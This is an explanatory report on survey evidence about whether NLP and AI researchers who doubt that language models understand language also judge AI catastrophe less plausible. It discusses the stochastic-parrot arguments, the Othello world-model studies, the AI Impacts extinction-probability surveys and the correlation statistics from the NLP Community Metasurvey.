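# Do people who doubt that language models understand also see less risk from AI? The survey evidence

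## The question and the terms it needs

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) put a list of contested statements to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense (the understanding item). And 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war (the catastrophe item). Were the researchers who agreed with one item mostly the same ones who agreed with the other?

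People often assume that those who doubt that language models understand also see less risk from AI. Someone who thinks a chatbot only imitates its training text seems to have little reason to fear it, because it is easier to picture a chatbot outwitting people if it grasps what it reads. Several surveys now offer evidence on whether people actually pair these beliefs. But understanding is only one of at least four things that people deny to language models, and the surveys differ in which one they cover.

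### Does predicting text take understanding?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. In the basic training that Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) describe in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, the program receives a stretch of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The difference between its prediction and the actual next token is used to adjust the program's internal numbers. After training on a massive quantity of web text, the program can write by predicting a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Chatbot makers train the model further on sample answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. They then add search, stored memory and other tools, as Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models*.

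Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a program could not learn what words mean from text alone, however much it received. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it. To understand is to get from the expression to the intention. Text supplies only the expressions, so on their account a program cannot learn the relation from it.

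Bender and Koller give the example of an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and then impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well. When the other castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with stock praise, although it has never linked "coconut" or "rope" to any object. But when she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful answer. Bender and Koller exempted systems whose training adds something to the text, such as photographs or labelled relations between sentences, and they accepted that text-only models learn some useful reflection of meaning.

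Sceptics took the phrase "stochastic parrot" from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). A stochastic parrot stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning". If the result seems coherent, the reader has supplied the coherence, because people read intentions into any fluent text in a language they speak. As experimental support, Bender and Koller cite a test of argument comprehension on which BERT, a leading model of the time, fell to chance once the questions were altered to cancel out giveaway words. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also warns that language models would spread stereotypes, serve deliberate misuse and win more trust than they deserve, partly because readers mistake their output for considered speech. These harms are far less severe than nuclear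 war, but they show that someone can deny that language models understand and still worry about AI.

The main reply is that predicting text well enough takes more than parroting. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that to predict the next token well, a program has to work out what produced the text, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote it. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that "next-token predictor" describes the task a program was trained on but doesn't settle what kind of program the training produced. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, and the people it produced can really do algebra.

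Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested the idea on the board game Othello. They trained a small model on 20 million games, each given only as a list of moves, without the board or the rules. Its top guess for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% before training. When they withheld from training every game that began with one of the four possible openings, the error rate rose only to 0.02%, so memorised games could not explain the result. They then looked for the board inside the model, using a second program that had access only to the model's internal activity. This program could tell whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, while on an untrained copy the rate never fell below 25%. When they altered the model's activity so that one disc changed colour, its predicted moves shifted to match the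 altered board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later reported the same kind of board layout in seven language models, with accuracy of up to 99%.

It is harder to say how far this carries over to English. A simple program can compute an Othello position from the list of moves, but no fixed rules lead from the sentences people write to the world they write about. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested something closer to ordinary language. They described invented languages to several models without giving sample sentences, and chose rules that conflict with the patterns of normal text, so that relying on those patterns would often produce a wrong answer. The models' answers shifted unevenly in the direction the rules required, and some models produced exact translations. Zimmerman and colleagues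 conclude that the strong parrot claim is false, but they decline to infer human-like understanding from that.

Sceptics also have newer evidence. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) reports that models trained to predict the next state of a simple artificial world failed to infer the parts withheld from training, even when one step of reasoning would have been enough. Training on sequences of several moves helped, but success dropped sharply as the reasoning required more steps. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take a position between the camps. They argue that findings about the models' internal workings make it hard to maintain that the models merely imitate, but also show mechanisms that differ from human thought.

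The evidence counts against the strongest version of the parrot claim, that surface word statistics explain everything a model does. But someone who follows Bender and Koller in reserving "understanding" for the recovery of a speaker's intention can accept the Othello result and still deny that models understand. Michael and colleagues left the word undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should adopt, so some of the disagreement behind the 51% may be more about what the word means than about the models.

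### Four separate denials

In this report, a deflationary view is any view that a language model lacks some mental quality its behaviour suggests. Whether people who hold such a view also see less risk from AI depends on which quality they think the model lacks.

One sceptical claim is that language models don't understand the words they use. When a chatbot produces a good recipe for bread, the sceptic says that the program connects the word "flour" only to other words.

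Another concerns intelligence, or progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Surveys define AGI in different ways or not at all. Someone might accept that a chatbot understands the contract it summarises and still expect it to struggle with a job unlike anything in its training. Mahowald and colleagues give a reason for distinguishing language from thought. The brain's language areas do not respond when people do arithmetic or logic, and people who have lost nearly all language to brain damage can still play chess. Skill with language is therefore poor evidence of skill at thinking, at least in humans, and vice versa.

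Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, and only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. Comparing this with the 51% doesn't show that researchers grant understanding more readily than intelligence, because the two samples came from different populations and the questions differed. The understanding item was about what some model *could* do with enough data, whereas Højer and colleagues asked about systems that already existed.

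A person can also deny that a language model has goals. On this view, a model, however persistent it looks, is like a satellite navigation system, which works out a new route after every wrong turn without wanting to arrive. Someone who holds this view can still accept that the system acts. Lin notes that a model connected to tools, with the results of each action fed back to it, can work as a controller that selects what to do next, even though every step is still a prediction of the next token.

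Finally, a sceptic may doubt that a model has feelings. When a companion chatbot writes that it missed its user, the sceptic holds that it had no experience of missing anyone. This doubt doesn't imply that the program is less capable, since a chess program can beat a grandmaster without having feelings.

People can hold some of these beliefs without holding the others. Lin credits language models with functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them human-like understanding, unified intentions and consciousness. Lin might well count as a believer in a survey on understanding but would count as a doubter in one on feelings. Someone could also attribute goals to a program without attributing understanding, for example by thinking that a program trained to trade shares pursues profit relentlessly but has no grasp of what money is.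 None of the four denials is by itself an opinion about danger. Lin, for instance, argues that treating models as mere parrots leads people to understate the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse.

### Shares and correlations

Suppose ten people answer yes or no to two questions: could a language model understand language, and is an AI catastrophe plausible? Five say yes to each. The three invented groups below all fit this description, and they differ only in which people say yes to the question about catastrophe.

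| Respondent | Could understand? | Catastrophe plausible? Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 7 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no | yes |
| 9 | no | no | no | yes |
| 10 | no | no | no | yes |
| **Correlation** | | **+1** | **+0.2** | **−1** |

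In all three groups, 50% of people believe that language models understand and 50% think catastrophe is plausible. In group A, everyone who believes in understanding also thinks catastrophe is plausible. In group B the two beliefs are barely related, and in group C only the doubters think catastrophe is plausible. The percentages alone therefore don't show whether the people who hold one belief also hold the other.

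A correlation puts a number on this. It runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two sets of answers move together, with zero meaning no consistent tendency either way. For yes/no answers the usual version is the φ (phi) coefficient, which Højer and colleagues used to see which criteria of intelligence their respondents tended to choose together. Let *a* be the number of people who say yes to both questions, *d* the number who say no to both, and *b* and *c* the numbers who give the two mixed answers. Then

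φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

In group B, *a* and *d* are 3 while *b* and *c* are 2, so φ = (9 − 4)/25 = 0.2. When the answers to both questions split evenly, as they do here, φ also equals the share of believers who think a catastrophe plausible minus the share of doubters who do, which is 60% − 40%. A correlation of 0.2 leaves many exceptions, in this case four of the ten people.

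In the survey by Michael and colleagues, nearly equal shares agreed with two statements about AGI, and the answers were definitely linked. Of the respondents, 58% agreed that AGI was important for the field, and 57% agreed that recent work was leading towards it. Among those who thought AGI important, 74% saw progress towards it, compared with 37% of those who did not. With no link, both figures would have been about 57%. The rounded shares give a φ of roughly 0.37, which cannot be calculated from the overall 58% and 57% alone.

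The same goes for the 51% of researchers who agreed with the understanding item and the 36% who agreed with the catastrophe item. If everyone who agreed with the catastrophe item had also agreed with the understanding item, the overlap would be 36% of the sample, and none of the doubters about understanding would think a catastrophe plausible. If the overlap were zero, nearly three quarters of the doubters would think one plausible. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 18%. Assuming both percentages are shares of the same people, they are compatible with any φ between about −0.77 and +0.74.

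Most surveys offer more choices than yes and no. Michael and colleagues used a four-step scale from "disagree" to "agree" and calculated Spearman's correlation, written ρ (rho), which ranks the answers to each question and compares the ranks. It doesn't assume that the step from "disagree" to "weakly disagree" is as large as the step from "weakly agree" to "agree". Values near 1 are rare for opinions of this kind, and the strongest ρ they found between questions from different parts of their survey was 0.43. If people who doubt that language models could understand also see less risk, answers to the understanding item and the catastrophe item should correlate positively. A negative correlation would mean that the doubters are more worried.

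## How surveys ask about catastrophe, and what AI researchers answer

Survey researchers have measured people's estimates of AI risk in at least five ways, and readers usually see all the results described as findings about "AI risk". A person can give an alarming answer to one of these questions and a reassuring answer to another without contradicting themselves.

### Five kinds of question

Some surveyors ask for a probability, such as the percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. Michael and colleagues asked only whether a catastrophe was plausible, and 36% agreed. Plausibility has no agreed threshold, so the 36% figure doesn't show what probabilities those respondents had in mind. A researcher who puts the chance of a nuclear-scale catastrophe at 2% might well call it plausible, while another who puts it at 10% might not.

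Surveys can also ask whether people exaggerate the danger. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the same survey, 58% gave a probability of at least 5% to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction. These shares add up to 113%, so at least roughly one respondent in eight must have given both answers. These people apparently think that much of the worry about AI rests on confusion but that the danger is real. A 2025 survey of AI experts, discussed again with the belief that AI is a tool, also asked respondents whether they agreed with statements.

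Surveys can also ask people how worried they are. AI Impacts described eleven scenarios and asked respondents to rate their concern about each on a four-point scale from "no concern" to "extreme concern". The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of the American public combines several answers into a risk index. Grace and colleagues point out that a high level of concern is ambiguous, because the respondent may think the scenario is likely, disastrous or both.

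Finally, surveyors can provide a blank box and count how many people mention catastrophe unprompted. This shows what people think of first, but someone who writes about unemployment could hold any view on extinction.

Two probabilities may not be comparable, since a lot depends on how bad the event has to be. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts in mid-2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%. For human extinction or something similar, the median among AI researchers in the surveys below is 5% or 10%.

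People who write about these surveys sometimes confuse the probability of an outcome with a percentage of respondents. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% probability. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reported this as 5% of experts predicting such an outcome, although at least half of the respondents had given it a probability of 5% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar mistake in 2025. It asked its panellists what percentage of the panel would later choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, then presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out the error, and the institute reworded its report, as the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* confirms.

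### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts led surveys of machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2016 survey covered 1,634 researchers, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the team contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. In 2023 the team expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses (15%). The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher than in 2023.

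In all three waves, the team told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. The term means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

In 2022 AI Impacts added direct questions about extinction, and each respondent who got one saw only one version, chosen at random. The outcome in every version is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, respondents give the probability of "future AI advances causing" this outcome. In the loss-of-control version, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third version, added in 2023, has the general wording plus "within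 the next 100 years".

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect | 2016 | – | 5% | 9% | – |
| | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
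| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The medians hardly change from year to year, but the answers aren't fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet its median was twice as high in both years. AI Impacts suggests that this could be chance, since different people answered the two versions, or that a more specific story feels more likely. Chance is not a good explanation for the 2023 difference, because the samples were larger and the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error.

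The 2023 mean for an "extremely bad" effect is also oddly low, at 9%, compared with 16% for the general extinction question. One would expect it to be higher, since respondents had to assume that very capable machines would exist, and "extremely bad" also includes disasters other than extinction. Respondents may have given the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

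It is also unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, from October 2025, Grace says the share may be low. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments, and the questions deliberately included permanent disempowerment. The answers therefore don't support a headline about a 5% chance that AI "wipes out humanity".

These figures are dated, since the last published wave closed in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Grace wrote in the FAQ that she had run another wave in 2024, with results "coming soon", but AI Impacts had posted no results on its blog by May 2026. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers to represent human researchers.

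The AI Impacts surveys provide almost no evidence on whether sceptics about language models see less risk. Their questions cover what AI will be able to do, when, and with what effects. Grace and colleagues report no item on whether language models understand, and they compare the extinction answers only between groups of respondents. The median estimate was 5% both in universities and in industry. It was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% for North America and Europe. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the matter had a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it, although people who are already concerned may think about it more.

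In the 2023 survey, between 649 and 667 respondents judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Of these, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. Grace and colleagues don't report whether the people who expected power-seeking also gave higher probabilities of extinction, but they have released the anonymised answers, so other researchers could check.

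### Objections to the AI Impacts figures

Several researchers criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume machines better than humans at every task, which some researchers do not expect. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

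Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the question on long-run effects, but the extinction questions mention only "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", and they produced similar medians. Grace adds in the FAQ that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because a respondent who imagines an engineered virus and one who imagines a robot uprising may both write 5%, and the answer doesn't show what either had in mind.

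A second group of objections concerns who responds. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey and suspected that surveys like this attract junior people and people keen to have their voices heard. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The survey team's comparison of 369 people who responded with 589 who did not partly supports her suspicion. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average, people in industry 61%, and women 66%. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that seniority had little effect on how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was.

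Grace's best reply to concerns about who chose to respond is that the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5% among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought about these impacts "a great deal". The invitation also described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. The result is therefore unlikely to come from people who were already deeply worried about AI, but we don't know what the 85% of people contacted who didn't respond would have answered.

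More obviously self-selected samples can give very different figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a Harvard event on existential risk from AI asked their audience nearly the same question, and the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite much lower figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The tournament question covered only extinction, so its wording may explain part of the difference from the AI Impacts figures.

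Critics also point to funding. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the 2023 survey, has links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of the movement's supporters regard AI as a threat to human survival. Grace replies that she has had little trouble finding money for this work, and that the team spends much of it on paying respondents so that people unconcerned about AI risk take part too. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then introduce the same bias to please the funder. The questions and data are public, so critics can look for bias themselves.

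I think the most worrying objection is that people who write 5% may not mean 5%.

 

In the same forecasting tournament project, college graduates gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when the organisers first showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1% and would be unlikely to write 5%. She also notes that nobody else seems to have found an effect of this size. Her point about rounding makes sense if people have a definite number in mind, but if they don't, the wording of the question may partly determine their answer. Grace lists inconsistent predictions among the survey's real weaknesses.

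### What people worry about most

A team at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", instead of asking for a number. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, the team's label for catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

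The 3.4% depends on how the team defined its categories. The team put an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" in a separate category (1.0%). It also had separate categories for worries about keeping AI under control or aligned with human values (4.0%), about superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and about unspecified safety problems (1.6%). The five categories add up to 12%, but the true share is probably lower because many answers were counted more than once, and the full list of categories adds up to about 137%. The response rate was only 4%, according to AI Impacts.

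Karanam's conclusion that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios is fair, and it is compatible with a median probability of 5%. A group of 100 researchers could all put the chance of extinction at 5% but mostly name misinformation as their greatest worry, because they are nearly certain that AI will flood the internet with false information. If 97 named misinformation and three named extinction, the open question would yield 3% and the probability question would yield a median of 5%. The AI Impacts survey found the same combination. Of the respondents who rated the eleven scenarios, 86% thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario, while the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% or 10%. But the UCL result can't confirm the 5%, because it would still be 3.4% if everyone else thought extinction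 impossible.

Some of the UCL answers combine doubts about AI's mental qualities with worry. One researcher worried that people fail to recognise that current AI is "not intelligent". Another feared what people do with much more "stupid" AI, rather than a rogue superintelligence. A third had no worries, because AI is "just a software". These are individual answers, so they show only that doubters may or may not worry, and that their worries need not involve extinction.

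Polls of the American public also mostly measure worry. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent polls with random samples and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center's poll of June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Nearly four in ten told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier (Semafor, *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Roser warns that wording matters; when Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it. Quinnipiac's 73%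 is the share of people who are concerned, so it doesn't mean that the public considers extinction more likely than researchers do.

### Round numbers and a long tail

Probabilities pose a separate difficulty for correlating answers with another belief, because the answers can be widely spread and skewed. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the general extinction question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. Most answers were near the bottom of the scale, but a minority were much higher, which is why the mean (16.2%) was more than three times the median (5%).

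This invented example shows how one extreme answer can affect the results. Ten researchers each state a probability of catastrophe. Five believe that language models could understand language, and five doubt it. In the second row, one doubter's answer changes from 5% to 90%.

| Believers' answers (%) | Doubters' answers (%) | Median | Mean | Ordinary correlation | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
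| 5, 5, 10, 10, 10 | 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 5% | 5.7% | +0.72 | +0.72 |
| 5, 5, 10, 10, 10 | 1, 1, 5, 5, 90 | 5% | 14.2% | −0.24 | +0.40 |

The median doesn't change, but the mean more than doubles. The ordinary correlation, which uses the size of each answer, changes sign, so doubters now appear to be the more worried group. Spearman's ρ counts 90% only as the highest answer, so it falls but stays positive. In a sample of a thousand, one person couldn't change the results this much, but a few dozen very high answers could.

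Another problem is that people tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%. Suppose two doubters privately put the risk at 3% and 4%, and two believers put it at 6% and 7%. If all four write 5%, the difference between the groups disappears from the data and no calculation can recover it. Rounding also helps to explain why the median has been so stable. Grace calculates that the median in 2023 would still have been 5% even if the least concerned tenth or so of respondents had dropped out unnoticed. That is reassuring about the median, but it is partly because so many people answered exactly 5%.

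The four-step agreement scale that Michael and colleagues used has no long tail of extreme answers, because nobody can answer more strongly than "agree". But it is even coarser, so a researcher who thinks catastrophe is barely plausible may give the same answer as one who expects it within ten years.

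## The belief that language models could understand language

The survey by Michael and colleagues is the best place to look for a link between doubts about understanding and doubts about catastrophe, because the researchers it surveyed judged both statements on the same scale. The team calculated a correlation for every pair of statements but did not publish the one for this pair, so readers have to infer what they can from the surrounding numbers.

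### How the team ran the survey

The team, most of them at New York University and the University of Washington, ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022. They took the idea from the PhilPapers surveys, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers for their positions on disputed questions. Michael and colleagues wanted to find out where researchers misjudge one another's views, so they asked respondents for their opinion on 32 statements and had them predict what share of their colleagues would agree with each. Some predictions were far off. On average, respondents expected 47% to agree that existing methods, with enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did.

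Respondents predicted opinion on each statement separately. The survey didn't ask them to predict whether people who doubted that language models could understand language would also dismiss the risk of catastrophe, so we don't know whether NLP researchers assume that the two doubts go together.

The team wanted to survey active researchers, whom they defined as people with at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met that condition, and all results below come from them. The team counted 6,323 people who qualified, so about 5% of them responded.

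These 327 people were not a random sample. The team advertised the survey on the ACL's mailing list, on Twitter and in Slack channels, handed out stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin, and wrote personally to 568 authors with many recent papers. They promised to give $10 to charity for each response. Twitter was the most common way people heard about the survey (37%). Most respondents were academics (73%). In total, 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the ACL's members, and only 8% lived in Asia or the Pacific, compared with 26% of members.

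In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed with the understanding item, compared with 31% in Europe. Weighting each region by its share of ACL members would have lowered overall agreement from 51% to about 47%. Michael and colleagues decided against such corrections, partly because the few respondents from Asia may not be typical of researchers there. They give no regional figures for the catastrophe item, so it is hard to tell whether the overrepresentation of US respondents affects the correlation between the two items.

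### What respondents were judging

For the item on understanding, respondents judged whether "some generative model trained only on text" could, "given enough data and computational resources", "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

This statement is fairly easy to agree with. A researcher who thought that GPT-3, a well-known model of the time, understood nothing could still agree if they thought a much larger successor might. To disagree, a respondent had to think that no amount of text and computing power would ever be enough, which is roughly what Bender and Koller argue. Someone who only thinks that the chatbots they have used don't understand may therefore belong with the 51% who agreed.

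The Decoder, a news site, reported that the other 49% "see no signs" of understanding, as though the question had been about existing models. The team's label for the item, "LMs understand language", could lead readers to the same mistake, but respondents saw only the full statement.

Because the team left "understand" undefined, two people could also agree for different reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such reasons. On one view, the meaning of a word like "justice" or "quark" lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and a program can learn those relations from text. On another, a model can refer to the mathematician Peano as people who never met him can, by picking up the name from a community that already uses it. Neither view obviously bears on whether the model is dangerous. Many respondents said they would have preferred a definition, but only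 3–5% dismissed any of the questions about understanding as ill-posed.

For the catastrophe item, respondents judged the statement "It is plausible that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could cause ...". As with the understanding item, people can agree without committing to much, since "plausible" can mean anything from possible to likely, as Michael and colleagues concede. The catastrophe item also covers every kind of AI, whereas the understanding item covers only language models, so someone could think that language models will never understand language and still fear other AI, such as software that scans radar for incoming missiles.

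Respondents' comments show that they had different scenarios in mind. Some thought it ridiculous that AI would cause a nuclear war, because nobody would hand it the "big red button". Others thought that in a tense enough political situation, a mistake by a system that supplied only one minor indicator could have catastrophic consequences. Doubting that AI understands is a reason to worry more about such mistakes, but less about AI outwitting the people in charge of it. Doubt could therefore be linked to more concern among some respondents and less among others, and these opposite links would partly cancel out in a single correlation.

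The team deliberately left a neutral option off the four-step scale and told people with even a slight preference to pick a side, so "depends, leaning negative" counts as "weakly disagree". People who couldn't decide could say that they knew too little, that the question was ill-posed or that they preferred not to answer. Fewer than 20% did so on any one statement, and the percentages here exclude them.

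The 51% and the 36% thus include people who barely lean towards agreement. Such answers tend to weaken a correlation, because someone undecided about both statements may agree or disagree with each almost by chance.

### How many agreed

Respondents were aware that the field was divided over whether language models could understand language. On average, they predicted that 49% would agree with the understanding item, and 51% did.

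When the statement was about a model that also learned from other material, such as images or sensor readings, agreement rose to 67%. At least about a third of the doubters must therefore have objected to training on text alone, not to the idea that a machine could understand language. Developers now train many chatbots on images as well, so some of the people whom the survey counts as doubters might say that those systems understand.

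Respondents also predicted the result for the catastrophe item well, guessing 37% on average when the actual figure was 36%. An annual report from Stanford University made the 36% figure widely known the following spring. Fortune (2023) wrote that many experts expected AI to be a watershed but that 36% "don't mean that as a positive".

Well over half of the respondents who found a catastrophe plausible also expected good results overall. Michael and colleagues report that 87% of all respondents thought future NLP research would have a positive impact on the world. Of these optimists, 32% found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of the other respondents, but the optimists far outnumbered the others. The team suggests that many respondents may have considered a catastrophe plausible but not likely, or may have expected the benefits to outweigh the risk.

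### The missing correlation

The team could have made the same comparison between people who believe language models can understand language and people who doubt it, but they did not publish one. They published several other Spearman correlations (ρ) with the understanding item. They placed people who gave no opinion in the middle of the scale, and found that leaving them out made almost no difference.

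| Statement (shortened) | Correlation with the understanding item |
|---|---|
| Recent progress is a significant step towards AGI | +0.42 |
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important NLP problem | +0.30 |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | −0.30 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | −0.35 |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | −0.38 |
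| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe | not printed |

Michael and colleagues use the first five rows to describe two types of researcher. The "LM optimist" thinks that larger models could solve most problems in the field and perhaps lead to AGI. The "LM pessimist" thinks that the field overrates size and should learn more from linguistics and cognitive science. They add that the correlations are too weak to sort individuals neatly into these camps. The belief that language models could understand language correlates most strongly with belief in progress towards AGI. This doesn't imply a correlation with belief in catastrophe, because people can expect AGI without fearing it.

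The paper shows the correlation between answers on understanding and on catastrophe only as a coloured square in a heat map, a grid in which each square's colour represents the correlation between two statements. The map covers all 496 pairs of statements and has no numbers printed on it. Michael and colleagues included the same kind of map, also without numbers, in the version they published in 2023. They also built an online dashboard for exploring the results, but they don't quote the correlation from it in either version.

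Other researchers can't easily calculate the correlation themselves. In the *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey*, posted on LINGUIST List, the team promised to put the results online in a form that protected people's anonymity, and the consent form limited public release to statistical totals. A single correlation among 327 people would hardly identify anyone, so the team could presumably still publish it.

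The team's list of the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the survey does, however, limit how large the missing correlation can be. The understanding item comes from the part on language understanding and the catastrophe item from the part on AGI and major risks, so the pair was eligible. It isn't on the list, and the weakest correlations there have a size of 0.28, so the missing correlation must lie between about −0.28 and +0.28.

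To see what this allows, treat both items as yes/no questions and use the φ coefficient. Let *p* be the share who agree with the understanding item (0.51) and *q* the share who agree with the catastrophe item (0.36). Then

share who agree with both = *pq* + φ√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)].

With φ at +0.28, this comes to 0.184 + 0.28 × 0.24, or about 0.25. So out of 100 researchers, 25 agree with both items. They make up 49% of the 51 believers in understanding. The other 11 people who find a catastrophe plausible are doubters, and they make up 22% of the 49 doubters. The same calculation for other values gives:

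| Correlation | Believers who find a catastrophe plausible | Doubters who find a catastrophe plausible |
|---|---|---|
| +0.28 | 49% | 22% |
| +0.11 | 41% | 31% |
| 0 | 36% | 36% |
| −0.11 | 31% | 41% |
| −0.28 | 23% | 50% |

The rows for ±0.11 mark the threshold for statistical significance in this survey. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong less than 5% of the time.

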